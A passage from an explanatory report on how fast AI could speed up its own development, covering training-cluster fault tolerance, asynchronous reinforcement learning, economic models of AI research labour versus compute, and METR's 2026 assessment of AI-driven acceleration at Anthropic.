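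They use data parallelism to isolate failures. They spread 98,000 H100s over four buildings and divided them into 12 groups, each holding a complete copy of a model with several trillion weights. When a chip fails, its group drops out and the other 11 keep training. Once repaired, the group copies the current weights from a healthy one while the others train, and contributes a gradient of zero for that step. All 12 groups therefore end the step with identical weights.

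| Training job | Chips | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three months | 9,600 | 97% |
| Meta | 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, restarting every chip | 98,000 | 44% (calculated) |
| Meta, restarting one group | 98,000 | 80% (calculated) |

The ByteDance figure comes from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Meta's two figures for 98,000 chips assume a failure every 18 minutes, and the 80% figure also relies on one short test in which the researchers shut down a group and brought it back. That failure rate may be too high, because Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on the 32,000-chip job. If each server has eight chips, the same rate would mean a failure about every 50 minutes on 98,000 chips. Full restarts would then waste about 20% of the time, and restarting one group would waste about 7%.

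While running normally, each chip performed about 450 trillion FLOP per second, or 45% of its maximum 16-bit rate. So utilisation was no worse than for Llama 3 on a sixth as many chips. Public benchmarks don't reach this scale. In the November 2026 round of MLPerf Training, an industry speed test, Nvidia's entries used up to 10,240 chips (Schilling, 2026, *MLPerf Training v6.1*).

Each step in Meta's test took about 20 seconds, more than 5,000 times the 3.6-millisecond minimum for a 100-layer model. Delay was therefore a very small part of the step.

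### Training across distant sites

Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are also outgrowing individual data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to link sites in different regions.

Data parallelism suits distant sites best because the sites exchange gradients only once per step. For the trillion-weight model above, sending 4 terabytes every 20 seconds takes 1.6 terabits per second. Epoch AI expected links between large data centres to reach 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. Signals take 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres of fibre, which hardly matters in a 20-second step. A company with fast links can therefore train across regions without changing its training method much.

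Groups with ordinary internet connections have to exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps on its own share of the text. The sites then average their changes to the weights, apply the average to a shared copy and start again from there. Exchanging data every 500 steps would reduce the 1.6 terabits per second to about 3 gigabits per second.

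However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so their changes partly conflict. In DeepMind's first tests, on models with up to 400 million weights, training across eight sites that synchronised every 500 steps still worked as well as ordinary training. Later tests on models of up to 10 billion weights suggested that larger models tolerate the method better. In 2024 Prime Intellect used the method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The chips were busy 96% of the time when all the sites were in the United States and 83% when they were spread around the world.

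INTELLECT-1 trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, less than a hundredth of a percent of the compute in the largest runs of 2026. The run shows that the method works, but not that it would work for a leading model. Training at many sites is also subject to the limit on batch size. Eight sites process eight batches in the time one site takes to process one, but beyond some number of sites, adding more would improve the model very little.

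### Waiting for long tasks in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning and at working as agents. The model attempts a set of tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. *DORA* (2026) describes these as sequential stages in a loop.

Thousands of attempts can run at the same time. But if the grade depends on the final result, the model can't learn from an attempt until it is over. In the standard method, an update also waits for every attempt in the batch, so

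total time ≥ number of updates × time for the longest attempt

More chips allow more attempts per update, which makes the gradient more reliable but doesn't shorten the longest attempt. The serial speed of each copy therefore directly affects how fast a developer can train a successor.

The table gives the minimum time for 1,000 updates, a number chosen for illustration. The 9,315 seconds is the average time that tools ran in the long coding sessions Yu and colleagues studied. The last column applies to a method, explained below, that allows updates while attempts are still running.

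| Longest attempt | Its duration | 1,000 updates, waiting for every attempt | 1,000 updates, if attempts may be eight updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens at 50 per second | 33 minutes | 23 days | 3 days |
| 1 million tokens at 50 per second | 5.6 hours | 231 days | 29 days |
| 1 million tokens at 300 per second | 56 minutes | 39 days | 5 days |
| The same, plus 9,315 seconds of tool use | 3.5 hours | 146 days | 18 days |
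| A project that takes a month | 30 days | 82 years | 10 years |

Long attempts also teach the model little for the computation they use. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a task at the limit of a model's ability can take more than a million tokens, and that a pass-or-fail grade then gives at most one bit of information. It cites the writer Steve Newman's remark that a model training on month-long projects would learn only one bit a month. More detailed grades would give more information.

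Waiting for the longest attempt also leaves most of the chips idle, since attempts vary greatly in length. Developers have therefore turned to asynchronous training, which updates the weights while some attempts are still in progress. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now uses this method for nearly all its reinforcement learning. Once enough attempts have finished, the system pauses the rest, updates the weights and resumes them. A long attempt may therefore contain text from several versions of the model.

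*DORA* describes two common approaches and their drawbacks. A system can start more attempts than it needs and drop the slowest, but the long attempts it drops may be the most useful for learning complex reasoning. It can also continue unfinished attempts with the new weights, as DeepSeek does, but then more than one version of the model produces a single attempt. DORA instead keeps several versions running, so each attempt can finish with the weights it started with.

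In all asynchronous training, however, the chips update the current model using attempts that began with older weights. According to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this often requires corrections to keep training from going wrong. Finished attempts also age while they wait to be used for training. Processing more attempts per hour therefore doesn't necessarily improve the model faster, according to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026). That paper's method of controlling the age of attempts improved learning on six sets of mathematics problems while keeping the time saved by asynchronous training.

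Asynchronous training reduces the minimum time per update but doesn't remove it. If an attempt takes τ seconds and the weights change every u seconds, the attempt is τ/u updates old when it finishes. To keep every attempt within k updates of the current model, updates must be at least τ/k seconds apart. Better corrections for old attempts allow a larger k. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes a correction that limits the influence of old attempts, and tests it in a simulation where longer answers tend to be older. In such a system, discounting old attempts could make the model learn less from the longest tasks.

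Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* predicts that longer attempts will also slow research, because each experiment with a training method takes longer. In a blog post, Goedecke raises the objection that AI progress doesn't seem to have slowed, even though models now train on harder tasks. One likely reason is that forecasters usually measure a task by how long it takes a person, while training time depends on how long it takes the model. An agent may need only an hour for a task that takes a person several days. Developers can also train a model on short tasks, since the skills it learns can carry over to long ones, and grade parts of a project before the whole is finished. These methods help least when the outcome takes weeks to appear, as when a research idea has to be tested in a large training run.

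## From more AI labour to faster AI progress

Chips and training methods determine how soon a developer can train a successor, but researchers first have to work out what to train. The argument that many fast copies would speed up this research assumes that AI labour equals the number of copies times the speed of each, and that progress speeds up in proportion to that labour. Both assumptions overstate the effect, by an amount that depends on quantities nobody has measured well.

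### Discounting extra copies

Economists who model research say that extra researchers "step on toes", because people working on the same problems duplicate one another's efforts. They usually represent the loss with an exponent:

effective labour = speed × copies<sup>λ</sup>

The parallel exponent λ (lambda) normally lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, doubling the number of copies doubles the labour. At λ = 0.5, doubling the labour takes four times as many copies. Speed has no such exponent, because a copy running twice as fast does the same thinking in half the time.

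In October 2027, the fictional company in AI 2027 runs 330,000 copies at 57 times human speed. AI 2027 counts this as the output of 19 million researchers, or 1.6 million person-years of work a month. That conversion is right only if λ = 1.

| λ | Effective labour (one person working alone = 1) | Multiple of the labour of a 1,000-person laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 million | 19,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 million | 5,900 |
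| 0.6 | 117,000 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 33,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 9,200 | 580 |

The drop from 19 million to 33,000 exaggerates the loss, because adding human researchers also brings diminishing returns. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers has the effective labour of only 32. The AI workforce would still have about a thousand times as much effective labour as the laboratory, with speed contributing a factor of 57 and numbers a factor of 18.

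Two fleets with the same throughput can also differ in effective labour. Dean lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second for the end of 2027. That fleet has almost the same total output as 330,000 copies at 57 times human speed, but at λ = 0.5 the smaller, faster fleet has about 30% more effective labour.

### How large is λ?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use λ = 0.6 but say they know of no good evidence about its value. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) include the same exponent in their model and leave estimating it to future work.

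The experiments with teams of agents give some hints about λ. Ten agents proved one theorem 4.2 times as fast as a single agent, which corresponds to λ = 0.62. For a collection of unrelated problems, λ should be close to 1.

But λ may change as a team grows. If 15% of the work on that theorem was serial, as Amdahl's law suggests, going from 10 agents to 100 would raise the speed-up only from 4.3 to 6.3, which gives a λ of 0.17 over that range. A laboratory can avoid some of this loss by starting new projects as it adds copies, though copies of one model may all pursue the same ideas. So a λ of 0.6 is a reasonable guess for a modest increase in staff, but much less reliable for a jump from 1,000 people to 300,000 copies.

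### Slow copies or fast ones

The value of λ decides how a company should use its chips. Dean's thousand chips can run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies 30 times as fast. The fast copies provide more effective labour if

30 > 440<sup>λ</sup>

which is true when λ is below ln 30 / ln 440, or about 0.56. The table repeats the calculation with the slower speeds worked out earlier for various delays between chips.

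| Assumed delay between chips | Speed of the fast copies (tokens per second) | Fast copies win if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,350 | 0.56 |
| LIMINAL's assumptions | 1,130 | 0.53 |
| Ring, 0.1-microsecond hops | 855 | 0.48 |
| Two 2.4-microsecond all-reduces per layer | 520 | 0.40 |
| Four 2.4-microsecond all-reduces per layer | 320 | 0.32 |
| Ring, 1-microsecond hops | 200 | 0.24 |

At λ = 0.5, a company with near-instant links between its chips should choose the fast copies, but one with 2026 links should choose the slow ones because of the longer hardware delay. At λ = 0.6, the slow copies are the better choice at every delay in the table.

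With one-microsecond hops, the alternative of 10,000 copies at 136 tokens per second beats the 1,000 fast copies whenever λ is above 0.17.

Longer texts favour the fast copies because fewer slow copies fit in memory. At 128,000 tokens per copy, only about 69,000 slow copies fit, and the fast copies do better if λ is below 0.75 with no delay, or below 0.34 with one-microsecond hops.

None of these thresholds accounts for time the copies spend waiting for outside processes, such as experiments. If this takes up much of their time, extra speed is worth less and the thresholds fall.

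### AI 2027's research multiplier

More effective labour doesn't speed up research in proportion, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A common way to combine the two is the Cobb–Douglas formula:

research output = labour<sup>α</sup> × compute<sup>1−α</sup>

Davidson and Houlden set α to 0.5. With a fixed stock of chips, a hundred times as much labour then makes research ten times as fast.

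AI 2027 gives its own estimates of the effect, which it calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means that algorithmic progress is ten times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. The table compares Dean's multipliers for 2027 with those the Cobb–Douglas formula gives for the same fleets, assuming λ = 0.6, the laboratory's usual chips, and copies that each do the work of one of its 1,000 human researchers.

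| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second | AI 2027's multiplier | Multiplier from speed and numbers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 4 | 23 |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 | 28 |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 50 | 34 |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2,000 | 39 |

The scenario's multiplier is lower than the formula's in the first half of the year, when its AIs are superhuman programmers but not yet full researchers. By the fourth quarter it is about 50 times the formula's. The speed and number of copies hardly change from the third quarter to the fourth, so nearly all of the multiplier's rise from 50 to 2,000 depends on each copy becoming far more capable. Limits on copies and speed therefore have little effect on that rise, which depends on how much better than human researchers an AI can be when experiments still take chips and time.

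Dean treats experiments as a growing bottleneck. In his forecast, the share of the company's computing power used for experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027.

The scenario's team based its multipliers partly on interviews, in which AI researchers said they would make progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That answer implies an exponent of only 0.22 for compute in a Cobb–Douglas formula, far below the 0.5 that Davidson and Houlden assume. The team also added up specific gains from abundant AI labour, such as smaller experiments and better choices of what to test, and got a multiplier of 5 for a superhuman programmer and 417 for a superhuman AI researcher.

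### Forethought's model

Davidson and Houlden model a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up progress by improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Their model starts after AI has taken over all of a company's research. "Software" covers algorithms, training data and everything else except computing power.

In the model, AI replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The 30-fold speed multiplies research output by 30<sup>0.5</sup>, or 5.5. The 30-fold increase in numbers multiplies it by only 30<sup>0.5 × 0.6</sup>, or 2.8. Together they make software progress 15 times as fast. If the 0.6 discount also applied to speed, progress would be 7.7 times as fast. Surveys and other methods gave estimates from 5 to 28 times as fast for an AI of roughly this ability. The model uses a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly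 because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

Better software then produces more AI labour, which improves the software further. Let S be the level of software, L labour and C compute. The growth rate of software is

growth rate = constant × (L<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>1−α</sup>)<sup>λ</sup> / S<sup>β</sup>

The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find as software improves. Since AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S, while C stays fixed. The growth rate is then proportional to S<sup>λα−β</sup>, so each time software doubles, the next doubling takes

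2<sup>β−λα</sup>

times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if λα is greater than β. Davidson and Houlden express this as the returns to software research, r = λα/β, which must exceed 1. Their median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so r is 1.2 and each doubling initially takes about 3% less time than the one before.

They estimate r from data on computer vision and then adjust it for the ways in which an intelligence explosion would differ.

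| Evidence or adjustment | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency in computer vision for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines with new methods to discover | 1.7 |
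| Returns decline by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Most of the adjustments are judgement calls, and leaving out any one of the last three would make the acceleration considerably stronger. The range they use, 0.4 to 3.6, gives roughly a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

The acceleration can't last forever, because software has some maximum efficiency. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first such AI takes 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, while a person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of 10<sup>24</sup>. Allowing for uncertainty, they think training could become 100 to a million times more efficient before it matches human learning, and then improve by another factor of 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup>. Together, these gains equal 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit.

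Software has recently doubled about every three months by their measure, so an initial speed-up of 8 shortens this to 11 days. Running their equations with median values gives about 26 doublings in the first year. That is 6.5 years of software progress at the recent pace, or a little over three years of overall AI progress, since they attribute half of recent gains to software and half to chips. With an initial speed-up of 2, there would be only about eight doublings. AI would improve no faster than it has recently, because the faster software progress would only replace the usual contribution from new chips.

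Across all the values they consider, Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works. They roughly estimate a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast.

A variant of the model allows for the time needed to train each new generation. Whenever the pace of progress doubles, the company uses some of its software gains to halve the length of training runs. This changes the results by no more than about two percentage points. However, the variant depends on better software always being able to shorten training, which is doubtful at the fastest rates of progress because sequential training steps and long reinforcement-learning tasks take a minimum amount of time.

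### Can labour replace experiments?

If AI labour grows a thousandfold but the supply of chips does not, a lack of compute for experiments could slow AI progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* names this as one of two main obstacles to an intelligence explosion, along with training time, and finds plausible ways round both. Sceptics reply that AI research is empirical, and that even after researchers make their experiments more efficient, they need more of them to find each further improvement.

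The Cobb–Douglas formula leaves little room for this objection, because enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. A more general formula, the one applied earlier to code and human review, allows other elasticities of substitution between labour and compute. With equal weights and fixed compute, research speed is

(½ + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

where L is labour relative to its starting level and ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity. When the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative and no amount of labour can raise the speed above 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas.

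| Elasticity | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Epoch AI has argued that an intelligence explosion would soon run out of compute, using an elasticity of about 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the case against borrowing such figures. The studies behind them typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, but not of faster or cleverer ones.

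The strongest reply is that the number of experiments can grow even when the number of chips doesn't. If AI algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. AI researchers could also test ideas at smaller scales, design experiments better and stop unpromising ones early.

Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's computing power, so the number of experiments close to that size has fallen. Algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the sceptic's objection, that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count and their number would stay fixed as AI labour grew. It is weaker evidence that labour can replace compute, because the compute available for smaller experiments grew enormously over the same period.

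Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute hardly limits the early stages of an explosion but could limit the later ones. Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Its conclusion about ρ rests partly on the view that a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible. That view comes from thinking through the savings AI researchers might make possible, and nobody has tested it.

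Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies did. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If labour and compute are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more compute per researcher.

The basic model gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, so AI labour could readily replace compute. A second model replaces total compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

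If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as algorithms improve, and to do so fast enough that human researchers alone could have set one off. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

Neither estimate is solid. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. This makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, so the second model can't show companies running more or fewer of them as their cost changed. The basic result is also fragile, since a different measure of compute prices lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

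Even within the Cobb–Douglas formula, the result depends on the weight given to compute. The post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* sets this weight at two thirds and finds that returns to software research then fall below 1. The same change in Forethought's median case, with λ and β held fixed, lowers r from 1.2 to 0.8, and progress slows down from the start. The post suggests giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, which would test the importance of compute far more directly than company accounts can.

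### What METR measured at Anthropic

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that help from AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

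The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

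Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that increase from METR's result. Training compute also drives progress and has not accelerated similarly, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because easy improvements run out sooner when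 research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12.

Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is different from having ten colleagues. To get ten times the effective labour by hiring, a laboratory would need 46 times as many people at λ = 0.6 and 100 times as many at λ = 0.5.

Cotra's calculation assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, 2026) argues that a company with more productive researchers would have a strong incentive to give them more chips. The post's formula has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. With these exponents, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if compute stays on its old path, but only 2.5 times if compute also rises to 2.5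 times that level. Allowing for such growth, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, not 80%.

Anthropic's supply of chips was not fixed, so its acceleration doesn't show that AI labour can drive progress without more chips. METR's assessment does show that AI can already speed up a leading laboratory noticeably, even though it can't yet replace the researchers. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

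The result is also several months ahead of the timeline in AI 2027, a forecast that many people considered extreme, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But the scenario's later multipliers of 50 and 2,000 require the acceleration to keep feeding on itself, which METR has not observed. A single change in the rate of progress can't show whether r is above 1.

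### Progress in the laboratory and change outside it

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it transforms society. For example, AI might find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They want researchers to study how to shorten such delays, for instance by replacing some trials with computer simulations.

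This view is compatible with METR's finding, because a laboratory could double its rate of progress while hospitals, courts and most companies changed at their usual pace. The view is therefore a stronger objection to forecasts of what takeoff would do to the world than to forecasts of takeoff itself. An AI company is also one of the easiest places to remove human delays, because the people who build the models can reorganise their own work around the models.

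Kapoor and colleagues raise a more direct difficulty for the argument from copies, which concerns the kinds of research AI can do. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. METR's estimate is mainly about well-specified tasks.

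If this gap persists, AI will speed up coding, testing and optimisation, while people still choose research directions and judge ambiguous results. By Amdahl's law, that human work would limit how much extra copies could help. The gap may not last, because stronger agents are already replacing the ones that failed these tests. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly as models improve.
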